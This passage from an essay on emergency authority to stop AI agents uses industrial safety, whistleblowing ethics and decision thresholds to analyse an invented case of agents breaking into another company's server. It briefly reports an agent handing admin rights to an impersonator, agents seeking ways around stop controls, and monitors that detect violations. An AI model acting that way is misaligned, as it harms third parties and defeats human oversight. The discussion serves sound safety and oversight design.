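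People who can only recommend a stop may also see little sign that anyone has heard them. Passenger alarms on modern trains work much like the refinery rule. Pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. This is sensible because a train may be harder to escape from in a tunnel than at the next platform. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen people, including some children, climbed out onto the track. Perez writes that much the same thing happened at Clapham Common in 2023, when about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves out.

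The alarm had worked on both occasions, but the passengers didn't know that and did something more dangerous instead. An employee who reports a danger and hears nothing back is in a similar position. She is more likely to act alone if nobody replies, and even a short reply, such as "I've seen this and I'm checking", gives her a reason to wait.

The refinery rule is under dispute. The Western States Petroleum Association, an industry group, sued over it in 2019 and settled with the state in 2024. The state then proposed amendments, including changes to how employees take part in safety work and choose their representatives. A bill called SB 966 would write the existing provisions, including the stop-work procedures, into statute so that regulators could not weaken them. Nick Plurkowski, a union leader quoted by LAist, described an industry where a regulation has to state "that it's okay to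 refuse work that could lead to your death". According to CalMatters' *SB 966* (2026), the bill moved to the legislature's inactive file on August 31, 2026. As of July, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025) listed no effective date for the amendments.

### When the person in charge may break the rules

Aviation and nuclear power have rules for when people may depart from other rules. Under the US aviation regulation 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command has final authority over the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from the flight rules as far as needed to deal with it. The pilot must then send a written report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) if it asks for one.

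The nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), is stricter. A plant may depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and if no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. Paragraph (y) requires a licensed senior operator to approve the departure first, and the plant must promptly notify the regulator. The condition about permitted actions is useful well beyond nuclear power because it makes people look for a solution within the rules before they break one. They only have to consider what is apparent at the time, not what an investigator might think of later.

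Under that condition, the engineer in the invented case would need to consider the less disruptive option, blocking the outbound route. If company policy lets her do that, and it would stop the logins, she has no need to break a rule. Otherwise, the nuclear rule would not help her much, because it gives the decision to a senior operator, and a US nuclear plant must have one on duty while it is running. Her employer has named a person to decide but has not made sure that person can be reached at 02:10 on a Saturday.

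People with clear authority to stop something dangerous don't always use it. When an approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is coming in too fast or too high, airlines require the pilot to abandon the landing, climb away and try again (a go-around). The Flight Safety Foundation's 2017 study of go-arounds found that pilots do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to Perez, even though they have the authority and training. Most unstable approaches presumably end in a safe landing, so the decision to continue usually seems right afterward. The aviation industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

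This figure is a strong reason to doubt that a clearer mandate will be enough. If trained professionals with full authority and an explicit instruction seldom stop, an engineer with a vague instruction and a $400,000 bill may be even less likely to. But the comparison is inexact, because a pilot has seconds to decide while busy with the landing, whereas the engineer has time to check the logs and call someone.

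### Why an abrupt stop can be dangerous

Pressing the stop button on an escalator is generally safe, though a sudden halt can make riders fall. Washington's escalators have therefore used a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which slows the steps over a distance of up to 60 inches.

In a refinery or chemical plant, a sudden halt can cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Material in the plant may be under pressure, very hot or partway through a reaction, and the running process keeps it under control. If someone cuts the power to a reactor's cooling pump, for example, the reaction continues to produce heat that is no longer carried away, and it may run out of control or release toxic gas. For this reason, US federal rules assign responsibility for emergency shutdowns to qualified operators, who follow the steps in a set order.

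Plants also have several layers of protection in case the operators fail. If a measurement crosses a set limit, an automatic system brings the process to a safe state that engineers defined in advance. Relief valves and physical containment are the next layers. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting it.

Stopping one hazard can also release another. In July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire. Perez recounts that firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air slowly leaked from the brakes,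 and the train rolled down into the town and derailed. The resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The firefighters dealt correctly with the danger they could see, but they had no way to know that the locomotive they shut down was helping to hold the train. This is the best argument for leaving a disconnection to someone like the infrastructure lead, who may know what else depends on the credentials, and it also supports writing such dependencies down where the person on duty can find them. After the disaster, Canadian and US regulators issued orders on how to secure a train once it has stopped.

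Stopping a software agent can leave a task half done, even though the agent holds no heat or pressure. An agent that loses its credentials while moving records between two databases may leave them in both places or in neither. Perez adds that someone must also close, one by one, the tasks a halted agent has left scheduled. If an agent controls physical equipment, the dangers of stopping that equipment suddenly apply in full. The engineer's agents are running a test, so suddenly revoking their credentials would be expensive, but nothing she has seen suggests it would endanger anyone.

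The California rule's phrase "partially or completely" matters for the same reason, since a partial shutdown can remove the danger while leaving the rest of the process running. Blocking the outbound route is the engineer's equivalent, and it is probably easier to reverse than revoking every credential.

### What carries over to AI agents

The separation between stopping and restarting seems to carry over well to AI. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019, before anyone had established the cause, though it let planes already in the air complete their next planned landing. It allowed the aircraft to fly again only in November 2020, after specifying the repairs each plane needed. The FAA stopped flights on early evidence but required proof that the danger had been removed before they resumed. OpenAI did not meet that standard when it resumed its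 tests on July 7.

The requirement that everyone know who is in charge also carries over easily to AI systems, since little about it is specific to the oil industry. A company can name a deputy on an on-call rota as easily as on an offshore platform.

Other features depend on physical conditions that AI agents lack. Bystanders can see a man caught in an escalator, but an agent may do harm through a series of steps that each look reasonable. In one experiment that Perez describes, Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori built a monitor that detected 94.7% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. A person watching the same steps might see no reason to stop the agent. Giving everyone permission to stop an agent will achieve less if hardly anyone can recognise the danger, so people may also need access to the monitoring tools.

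A person also has to be next to an escalator to press its stop button, whereas an instruction to an AI agent can come from anywhere. Perez reports that one agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. For an AI agent, "anyone may stop" therefore has to mean any employee whose identity the system has checked. That requirement excludes some people. If an agent lets a connected oven overheat, the only person in the kitchen may be a child who has no account to turn it off with.

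An AI agent, unlike a train or a chemical reaction, may look for ways around a stop, and it may be able to reach the controls meant to stop it. Human attackers have already targeted such controls. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that attackers had built to reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A stop for AI agents therefore has to rely on credentials and network controls that the agents cannot change.

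Finally, the offshore rule applies when a condition could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. A leaked password in use on another company's server would rarely meet that definition, so even an employer that copied the rule word for word would not have authorised the engineer to act. An offshore worker who stops a job may also be saving her own life and those of the people beside her, while the engineer would be protecting a company she doesn't work for, at her own employer's expense. If people hold back even when their own lives are in danger, the engineer has more reason to do so, because she has less at stake personally and her managers will certainly notice the expense.

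## When it is right to act beyond one's authority

An employee who lacks the authority to stop an AI system may still be the only person who can prevent harm in time. Philosophers seem to have written little about that exact situation, but they have argued for decades about whistleblowing, in which an employee also breaks her organisation's rules to protect other people.

### The case for keeping to one's mandate

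An employee agrees to work under her company's rules, and the company pays her on that understanding. If she makes a decision the company has reserved for someone else, she breaks the agreement even if she decides well. ACM (2018), a professional association for computing, requires computing professionals to follow their employer's policies unless they have a compelling ethical justification for breaking them. The National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, similarly expects engineers to act as "faithful agents or trustees" of their employers.

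She may also know too little to decide well, like the firefighters at Lac-Mégantic who didn't know about the brakes. She can easily miss this gap because she sees the alarm but not what depends on the system.

When only a named person may decide, the company knows whom to question afterwards. An employee who acts without authority can admit what she did, but she can't repay the loss. If the engineer in the invented case revokes all the credentials for no good reason, her employer loses $400,000 and she may lose her job.

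It also matters what would happen if everyone acted this way. Suppose forty employees can disconnect a system and each does so whenever she feels sure she should. Even if thirty-nine of them have excellent judgment, the system goes down whenever the fortieth makes a mistake, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

These are good reasons against a general licence to act on one's own judgment. They are weaker reasons against a narrow exception, such as one for emergencies in which nobody with authority answers and colleagues could later check the evidence. Forty employees who followed that rule would rarely need to use it. But an employee who did use it could still lack important knowledge, which is one reason to prefer a mild step to a drastic one.

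### The case for exceptions

Most people accept that they should prevent serious harm to others when doing so takes little sacrifice. The standard theory of whistleblowing starts from that duty, according to Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle*. Taking a job doesn't obviously cancel it. The company whose server the agents have entered never agreed that only the infrastructure lead may stop them. The employer's rule determines which of its own staff should decide, but it gives the other company no reason to tolerate a break-in while the lead can't be reached.

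Complicity gives some employees a stronger reason to act than others. The on-call engineer keeps the agents running as part of her job, so if she sees them break into a server and carries on as usual, her work contributes to the break-in. An accountant who saw the same log would not be contributing in this way. An employee can also become complicit by staying silent if her role obliges her to speak up. But the engineer would end her silence by leaving the lead a message, so complicity is a better argument for reporting the break-in than for stopping it herself.

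Another justification is the consent that a reasonable employer would give. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency because the patient would almost certainly agree. Similarly, an employer that reserves a decision for one person probably doesn't want everyone else to let a disaster happen because that person can't be reached. Section 2.8 of the ACM's code comes close to this idea. It requires anyone who accesses another party's system to have either "a reasonable belief that such an action would be authorized" or a compelling belief that the access serves the public good. The words "would be" allow for permission that nobody has yet given.

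An employee can predict whether her actual managers would give that consent, or ask whether a reasonable employer ought to give it, and the answers may differ. Her managers might let the agents run until morning to save $400,000. If she decides that a reasonable employer wouldn't do that, she is making her own moral judgment and should not pretend that she is carrying out her employer's wishes. The difference hardly matters when the step is cheap, because few employers would object to losing $20,000 to end a break-in coming from their own network.

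### De George's conditions and Davis's objections

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known conditions for whistleblowing. He considered it permissible to go public when three of them hold, as The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* explains:

1. The firm's product or policy will do serious or considerable harm to employees or the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate supervisor and made her moral concern known.
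3. If the supervisor did nothing effective, she has exhausted the firm's internal procedures, which may mean going as far as the board.

Two further conditions turn the permission into an obligation. The employee must have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change. Ethics Sage presents all five as conditions for permission, which makes De George sound stricter than he is. In his view, an employee who has a well-founded worry but no documents may speak out, though she doesn't have to.

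Michael Davis, in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, objects that this theory doesn't fit the facts about real whistleblowers. One mismatch, which he calls the paradox of burden, is that the theory rests on a duty to prevent harm when doing so requires little sacrifice, but whistleblowing usually requires a great deal. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) notes that employers demote, bully and fire whistleblowers, and that some whistleblowers go to prison. If the duty applies only when the sacrifice is small, hardly any whistleblowers had a duty to speak.

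The paradox of missing harm is that many whistleblowers expose wrongs, such as deception, that don't threaten the kind of harm De George had in mind. The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers rarely prevent the harm, so few could have had good reason to expect success.

Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. In his theory, an employee must reveal what she learned through her work for a legitimate organisation if she belongs to it voluntarily, believes it is doing something seriously wrong, and believes her own work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be well grounded and true. She doesn't need to expect that speaking out will prevent anything.

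The Challenger disaster shows where the two theories differ. The night before the space shuttle's launch in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made its booster rockets, argued that cold weather could make the rockets' seals fail. His managers overruled him, and seven astronauts died the next day. Boisjoly later told a presidential commission what had happened. His testimony came too late to save the crew, and Davis holds that he gave it to avoid taking part in his company's wrongdoing. Defenders of De George reply that Davis has misread both De George's theory and cases such as this one. Their reply has some force, since an honest account of a disaster may well prevent later ones.

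The complicity theory probably better explains why whistleblowers feel they have to speak. It is less useful to someone who has to decide quickly, because it requires the whistleblower's beliefs to be true, and an employee at 02:10 can only check whether she has good grounds for hers.

### What changes when the act is a disconnection

If a whistleblower's evidence is poor, journalists and regulators will probably ignore her, and the company will carry on much as before. Disconnecting an AI system lacks this safeguard because it takes effect whether or not anyone else believes the person who does it. Good evidence must therefore be a condition for disconnection to be permissible, whereas De George required it only for whistleblowing to be obligatory.

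De George also assumed that the employee had time, but she can't work her way up to the board while agents are logging in to a server. According to EBSCO, experts generally accept that even whistleblowers can skip internal channels when someone is in immediate danger or when the employer would have a chance to destroy evidence. For a disconnection, exhausting internal procedures amounts to spending a few minutes phoning everyone who might have the authority.

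His condition about success is easier for an engineer to meet. A whistleblower can only hope that publicity will change something, while an engineer who revokes a credential can usually see whether the logins stop. That removes much of the paradox of failure and makes it more plausible that she sometimes has a duty to act.

Disconnecting a system also affects different people than whistleblowing does. A whistleblower bears most of the consequences of speaking out herself, though TU Delft, which teaches De George's conditions to engineers, warns that unjustified whistleblowing may also harm the organisation. A disconnection immediately costs the employer money and may interrupt the work of customers who have done nothing wrong. An employee has less right to put other people's work at risk than her own career.

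There is some disagreement about whether unauthorised disconnection or whistleblowing is more disloyal. Disconnecting an AI system exposes no secrets, and the company can usually restore the system's access, whereas it cannot undo a leak. But an employee who disconnects a system makes a decision that a whistleblower would leave to others. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, describes the unauthorised disclosure of state secrets as "political vigilantism", because the person crosses a boundary to challenge how others use power. She thinks it may still be right within suitable limits. Her description fits an unauthorised disconnection at least as well.

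### Section 2.8 of the ACM code

Teach-ICT's copy of the *ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* contains an earlier version of section 2.8, which allowed computing professionals to access systems "only when authorized to do so". In 2018 ACM added an exception for access "compelled by the public good". In exceptional circumstances, a professional may now use unauthorised access to disrupt malicious systems, but must take extraordinary precautions to avoid harming others.

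ACM illustrates this with a fictional web host called Rogue Services. Most of its customers spread malware and spam, and Rogue has refused repeated requests to stop them. A team of security companies and government organisations builds a worm, a program that spreads by itself, to destroy the malicious services. ACM considers the aim consistent with its code but says the team should use such methods only when others have failed. The worm might also escape to other networks or destroy the data of honest retailers who use the same host. ACM's *Case Study*, a shorter version of the example, says a better solution would have included more precautions to protect the retailers.

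The example is based on a real but less dramatic episode. In November 2008, the company that connected the web host McColo to the internet cut it off, which disrupted several of the world's largest botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The connection belonged to that company, so nobody had to break into McColo or destroy its data.

Section 2.8 doesn't exactly fit the case of the invented engineer. She would be using her own login on her employer's systems, while the agents have unauthorised access to somebody else's. If it can be right to break into a stranger's network to stop serious harm, it should be easier to justify revoking a credential on a system she helps to run. But the team in ACM's example consisted of several organisations that could check one another's reasoning, whereas she would be deciding alone.

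Section 2.3, on breaking the rules of one's own organisation, is more relevant to her. Under that section, she should consider challenging a rule through existing channels before breaking it, and she must accept responsibility if she does break it.

### A test for acting without authority

These sources, together with the nuclear rule on emergencies, suggest seven conditions. The combination is a proposal and not an established standard.

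| Condition | What the employee needs to do or show | Closest source |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and imminent harm | People will suffer substantial harm before anyone with authority can act | De George's first condition |
| Evidence that others could check | She can point to logs or other records | De George's fourth condition |
| No authorised person reachable in time | She has tried the named person, any deputy and their superiors | De George's second and third conditions, shortened |
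| Least drastic effective act | She takes the mildest step that would stop the harm | The nuclear rule |
| Reversibility | She prefers a step that the company can undo | ACM's malware example |
| Openness | She tells the people in charge at once and records what she did | ACM's section on honesty |
| Readiness to answer for it | She lets others judge her decision | ACM's section 2.3 |

People could reasonably dispute several of these. ACM defines harm much more broadly than the offshore rule does, and includes unjustified damage to property and unjustified disclosure of information. Under its definition, a break-in at another company easily counts. The broader definition seems better for software, which mostly causes this kind of harm, as long as the employee takes only mild steps against the lesser harms.

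The word "imminent" can also be misleading, because some harms develop slowly but become impossible to undo at a certain point. The test is whether someone with authority can act before then. An employee who discovers a slow data leak on a Friday evening may therefore have good reason to wait for an answer, but not necessarily until Monday.

Sources disagree on how sure someone must be before disconnecting a system without permission. Davis requires true beliefs, De George requires evidence that would convince an impartial observer, and the ACM requires a "reasonable" belief in one case and a "compelling" one in the other. De George's standard suits a disconnection best, because colleagues who were not under pressure that night will review the logs the next morning. The confidence required should also depend on how much harm would come from disconnecting the system by mistake and from wrongly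 leaving it running.

Reversibility is better treated as a strong preference than a strict requirement. If only an irreversible step would save someone's life, it would be strange to forbid it just because it cannot be undone. And no disconnection is completely reversible, since the company can restore access but not the lost hours of work.

The last condition is ambiguous. The employee owes her employer an honest account of what she did and why, and the employer should judge it fairly. But it's unclear why she should deserve punishment if she did what a reasonable employer would have wanted, though some people think that anyone who breaks a rule on principle should accept the punishment, as many have argued about civil disobedience.

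### Stanislav Petrov's phone call

In the early hours of September 26, 1983, computers at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, suspected a mistake. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) explains that his training had led him to expect an all-out attack, and that he didn't completely trust the new satellite system. A separate group of radar operators had seen no missiles, but the protocol was to rely on the computers. Petrov phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. An investigation later found that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as a launch.

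It is doubtful that Petrov broke the rules or that he saved the world, though he is famous for both. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) calls his decision a breach of his instructions, yet also reports that the decision rested with the duty officer. Petrov told the BBC, "That was my job." The computers sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, at least three higher levels would have assessed it, and the Soviet Union would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on its territory before launching.

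Petrov feared a harm as serious as any could be, and the radar reports were evidence that others could check. Unlike the engineer, he could reach his superiors, and he did. They already had the alarm, and he added his honest opinion, so they could still overrule him. His case is therefore a poor precedent for acting alone when nobody answers, but a better one for telling superiors what one believes when the procedure calls for only a computer's output. If he had cut the line so that no alarm reached them, he would have failed the test, even though the alarm was false.

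Petrov later put the odds that he was right at 50-50. His decision was defensible at those odds because other people could still correct him. The army first praised him and then repeatedly interrogated him, according to the National Security Archive, and finally reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook.

### Donald Trump's Twitter account

On November 2, 2017, President Donald Trump's Twitter account disappeared for 11 minutes. Twitter first blamed "human error", then said a customer support employee had deactivated the account on their last day at work (NPR, 2017). NPR wondered whether this was civil disobedience.

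Almost four weeks later, a contractor called Bahtiyar Duysak came forward. Someone had reported the account for a violation, and the report reached him near the end of his final shift. He began the deactivation, closed his computer and left the building, according to NPR's *Man who deactivated Trump’s Twitter account* (2017). The account went offline some hours later, and nobody has explained the delay.

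Duysak's motives are unclear. Fortune's *An Ex-Twitter Worker Claims He Shut Down Donald Trump’s Account* (2017) reports that he said the opportunity fell into his lap and he decided to take it. But he also called it a mistake. In an interview in WPTV's *The guy who took down Trump's Twitter account*, he said he hadn't double-checked things, never expected the account to go offline and had no political grudge.

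Even if he did it on purpose, he would fail most of the test. The published accounts mention no serious or imminent harm, and the report concerned an unspecified violation. He acted during a working day at the company's headquarters, so he could presumably have asked someone. He doesn't seem to have told a colleague before he left, and he came forward only after reporters had tracked him down. Twitter could easily reverse the deactivation and did so within minutes, which limited the damage but gave him no reason to do it.

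Duysak also insisted that he had done nothing he "wasn't authorized to do". That may be true of his software permissions. A former senior employee said that many staff could suspend an account and fewer could deactivate one, with a single click, according to Security Today's *Trump Account Deactivation Raises Twitter Security Questions* (2017). But software access doesn't show that his mandate covered the president's account. That depends on Twitter's internal rules, which the company has not published. Duysak said those rules should have prevented the deactivation even if he had intended it.

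### The engineer at 02:10

In the invented case, the break-in is under way and each new login may expose more of the other company's data. Nobody's life seems to be at risk, but this is serious harm by ACM's definition. The logs are evidence that anyone can check later. They don't show whether the other company agreed to a test, so the engineer should quickly look for a written agreement.

One unanswered call to the infrastructure lead isn't enough. She should also try the lead's manager, the security team and anyone else who might have the authority, which takes minutes. If none of them answers, blocking the outbound route would probably pass the test. It costs a twentieth as much as revoking every credential, and the company can unblock the route as soon as the lead calls back. Blocking the route may even be within her mandate, since the policy reserves only the credentials to the lead.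 Either way, she should tell the lead straight away what she has done.

Revoking all the credentials at that point would be harder to defend, because a cheaper step is available. If the agents got around the block, she would have to decide whether the continuing break-in was bad enough to justify a $400,000 loss, and the test alone can't settle that.

She is probably morally required, not just permitted, to block the route. She has the documents De George requires and a good chance of success, and her own work keeps the agents running. The main doubt is about what she might lose. If her employer fires people for this sort of thing, the paradox of burden applies again, and it is hard to say that she must give up her job to spare another company a few more hours of intrusion. Whether the law would protect her is a separate question.

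### When an authorised person has said no

The engineer's position would be very different if the lead had answered, listened to her and refused to disconnect the agents. She could no longer claim that her employer would consent, because someone entitled to speak for it had just declined. The lead would also have considered her evidence along with information she may not have. The possible harm to the other company, and her part in it, would be the same.

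Professional codes mostly direct an employee in this position to tell more people. ACM says it may be necessary to "blow the whistle" if leaders don't act on a risk. Under the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, engineers whose judgment is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Neither body gives its members a general right to take control of a system themselves. In ACM's malware example, a refusal by Rogue Services did help justify drastic action, but Rogue Services had no authority over the people it refused, whereas a manager has authority over an employee.

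How much weight the refusal deserves depends largely on the lead's reason for it. If the lead says that the other company agreed to the test, the engineer should normally accept that, though she can ask to see the agreement. If the lead admits that it is a break-in but doesn't want to lose the work, the refusal deserves less weight, because the lead's authority to spend the employer's money doesn't extend to letting the agents use somebody else's server. Even so, a bad decision by the lead doesn't give the engineer the authority to decide. There is usually someone above the lead, and the engineer should call that person next.

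She should also make sure that the person who refuses has stop authority, because an order from someone without it is closer to advice. On the Deepwater Horizon, it was unclear whether the captain or the installation manager had that authority.

An employee may sometimes be right to act against a refusal. Suppose Boisjoly had been able to halt the countdown himself. Seven lives were at stake, he had engineering data to show anyone who asked, his managers had heard him and given way to pressure to launch, and a halt would have meant only a delay. It's hard to believe he would have been wrong to halt it. But many engineers have felt as sure as he did with less evidence, and people tend to forget the launches that went well despite their objections.

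A reasonable standard is that an employee may disconnect a system against an explicit refusal only if lives or something as serious are at stake, the refusal doesn't rest on facts she can't check, nobody more senior can respond in time, and the company can easily undo what she does. The break-in in the invented case would not meet this standard, because nothing suggests that anyone is in physical danger. The engineer could appeal to someone above the lead, put her objection in writing and refuse to keep the agents running. Someone who accepts Davis's theory might add that she must tell someone outside the company if her work would otherwise contribute to the wrong.

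## Weighing a needless stop against a late one

A *needless stop* is a disconnection made when there was no real danger. A *late stop* is a necessary disconnection that comes after avoidable harm, or never comes. An employee who can't reach the authorised person risks a needless stop if she acts and a late one if she waits. How sure she needs to be before acting depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

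### How likely the danger has to be

Let C be the harm done by stopping the system, L the harm that a real danger would do before the authorised person stops the system, and p the probability that the danger is real. Assume that the authorised person will eventually answer, judge correctly whether the danger is real, and stop the system if it is.

If the employee acts now, the company pays C whether or not she is right. If she waits and there is no danger, nobody loses anything. If she waits and the danger is real, the harm L occurs and the company still pays C later, when the authorised person stops the system. Acting therefore costs C, and waiting costs p × (C + L) on average. Acting is cheaper when

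p > C / (C + L).

The same formula exists in medicine. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without more tests. Their threshold is 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. B corresponds to L, and H to C. Doctors have not widely adopted the formula and usually weigh benefit and harm by intuition. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that they may treat suspected malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

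Suppose the break-in in the invented case, if real, does $1 million of harm an hour. The table gives the probability above which the engineer should act.

| Step | Cost of stopping | Lead answers in 15 minutes ($250,000 of harm) | Lead answers in six hours ($6 million of harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke all credentials | $400,000 | 62% | 6% |
| Block the outbound route | $20,000 | 7% | 0.3% |

How confident the engineer must be before acting depends only on the ratio of C to L. A six-hour wait does 24 times as much harm as a 15-minute one. If the lead will call back in 15 minutes, she has to be fairly confident that a stop is needed before she revokes everything. If the lead is asleep until morning, one chance in sixteen is enough. A company that makes sure somebody answers quickly therefore gives its staff much less reason to act without permission. The narrower block costs a twentieth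 as much as full revocation, so she can reasonably use it on weaker evidence, and it wastes far less money if she is wrong.

The engineer probably doesn't know how long the lead will take to answer. Suppose 15 minutes and six hours are equally likely. If she thinks the probability of a real break-in is between about 7% and 44%, the plan with the lowest expected loss is to wait 15 minutes and revoke the credentials only if she hears nothing. Above that range she should revoke them at once, and below it she should leave them alone.

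The engineer could also check before acting. A later version of the medical model, which *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* dates to 1980, has two thresholds. A doctor does nothing below the lower one, treats at once above the upper one, and investigates in between. If a five-minute search for a written agreement would settle the matter, the delay would cause about $83,000 in harm in a real break-in. Replacing L with that figure gives an upper threshold of 83% for full revocation and 19% for the block. If she puts the probability of a break-in at 50%, for example, she should block the route first, then look for the agreement before deciding whether to revoke everything.

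### When the formula needs adjusting

The formula applies only if somebody will eventually pay to stop a real danger. If the break-in would end by itself, or the lead would let it continue, waiting saves the company C and the threshold becomes C/L. Revoking everything to prevent $250,000 of harm would then not be worth the $400,000 cost, even if she were certain of the break-in. Over six hours, the threshold would rise only from 6% to 7%.

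It also assumes that the step works. If the block has only a 50% chance of keeping the agents out, its threshold doubles, from 7% to 15% for the shorter wait. Once a block is in place, full revocation can prevent less harm. If the block removes nine-tenths of the harm over six hours, revoking everything as well would save at most $600,000, which raises the threshold for revocation from 6% to at least 40%.

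L includes only future harm. If the agents have already copied everything on the server, disconnecting them quickly may achieve little.

A subtler mistake is to count the same doubt twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the classic formula fails when the disease is defined partly by the outcome that treatment should prevent. In the invented case, p is the probability that the agents are breaking in without permission, and L is the average harm if they are. Since p already covers the chance that the other company agreed to a test, the engineer will wait too long if she also lowers L for that reason.

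Nobody at 02:10 can know the harm per hour precisely, but this matters less for the block than one might expect. Even if the true figure were $100,000 an hour, a tenth of the assumed amount, the block's threshold for a six-hour wait would be only about 3%.

### What money leaves out

Some consequences have no obvious monetary value. If someone could be injured, L may be so large that even a small probability justifies a stop. But if the agents control physical equipment, a sudden stop could also injure someone, and that risk should be counted in C.

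Irreversible harm deserves more weight than reversible harm of the same size. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but if an agent is about to delete the last backup, the company may lose all of its data by waiting an hour. Both stopping an agent and waiting can destroy evidence. Revoking credentials may end a process before anyone has recorded what it was doing, while an agent that keeps its access may erase its own logs. When OpenAI took Artifactory offline in July, its responders kept a copy of the storage.

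Other services may also depend on the credentials, as the train at Lac-Mégantic depended on the locomotive. Suppose revoking them has a 5% chance of bringing down a customer service at a cost of $10 million. That adds $500,000 to the average cost of full revocation and raises its threshold for the 15-minute wait from 62% to 78%. The engineer may not know whether such a service exists, which gives her another reason to start with the block.

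Finally, the two costs fall on different companies. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight to the medical formula for patients who mind the harms of treatment more or less than the harms of disease. If the engineer counts each dollar her employer loses as two because she works there, the 62% threshold rises to 76%. It's hard to see why the other company should accept that weighting, since its server is under attack. Equal weights seem fairer, though someone who stresses an employee's duty of loyalty could disagree.

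### The unilateralist's curse

The calculation so far assumes that only the engineer could act. When many employees can disconnect a system, the unilateralist's curse also matters. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) includes the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done so and didn't, but one person who underestimated the harm was enough to cause it.

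"The Unilateralist's Curse" models a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and who each estimate the value of an action with some random error. If the action is harmful and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the probability that at least one of N people does it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. (Here p is a person's chance of making a mistake, not the probability that a danger is real.) This can happen without selfishness or bias because the person with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone, and the more people there are, the more that estimate is likely to be too high. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, the chance that at least one of four people acts is about 50%.

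Suppose each of 50 employees has a 2% chance of wrongly stopping a safe run. The chance of at least one needless stop is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse, when one person can block a project alone, as with vetoes in the UN Security Council. Disconnecting an AI system blocks its run, so Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, would have people with that power raise their estimate of the run's benefit.

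A company can give people the power to block a stop. If three managers must all approve a disconnection, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing, they will block a necessary stop about 49% of the time, so late stops will be common. If anyone may stop the system and the three approvals are needed only to restart it, needless stops will be common and long instead.

According to Bostrom and colleagues, the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo the action, but it still wastes effort and can lead to a tug-of-war. For example, one engineer might block a route and a colleague might unblock it because he thinks she is wrong.

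### What a second person prevents and costs

One remedy is to require two people to agree before either stops the system. If all 50 employees judge independently, the chance that at least two want to stop a safe run is about 26%, compared with 64% for at least one.

This figure assumes that a mistaken employee can keep asking colleagues until she finds one who agrees with her. If the second person must be one colleague named in advance, a needless stop happens only when that colleague is also mistaken, and the chance falls to about 1%. However, a necessary stop would then have to wait if that colleague was asleep.

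The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same trade-off in the 1980s. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) summarises their work as showing that an organisation accepts fewer bad proposals, but also rejects more good ones, when every decision-maker must approve. If the proposal is to disconnect a system, rejecting a good one means stopping the system late.

To see the drawback, suppose each person on duty has an 80% chance of recognising a real danger. With 50 people watching, somebody will almost certainly stop the system under either rule. At night, when two people are watching, the chance of a stop depends much more on the rule.

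| Situation | One person may stop the system | Two people must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Safe run, 50 people watching: needless stop | 64% | 26% |
| Safe run, two people watching: needless stop | 4% | 0.04% |
| Dangerous run, two people watching: no stop | 4% | 36% |

Whether requiring a second person is worthwhile depends on the step. Suppose one night run in 200 is dangerous and would do $6 million of harm before morning. If one person could revoke all the credentials, needless and late stops would cost about $17,000 a night on average, against $11,000 if two people had to agree. For the $20,000 block, the averages are about $2,000 with one person and $11,000 with two. Under these assumptions, the company should require a second person for full revocation but not for the block.

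The figures leave out the time it takes to find the second person. If that takes 15 minutes, a real break-in does another $250,000 of harm even when both people then agree. If only one person is on duty and the rule has no exception, she can't stop the system.

### Whether two people judge independently

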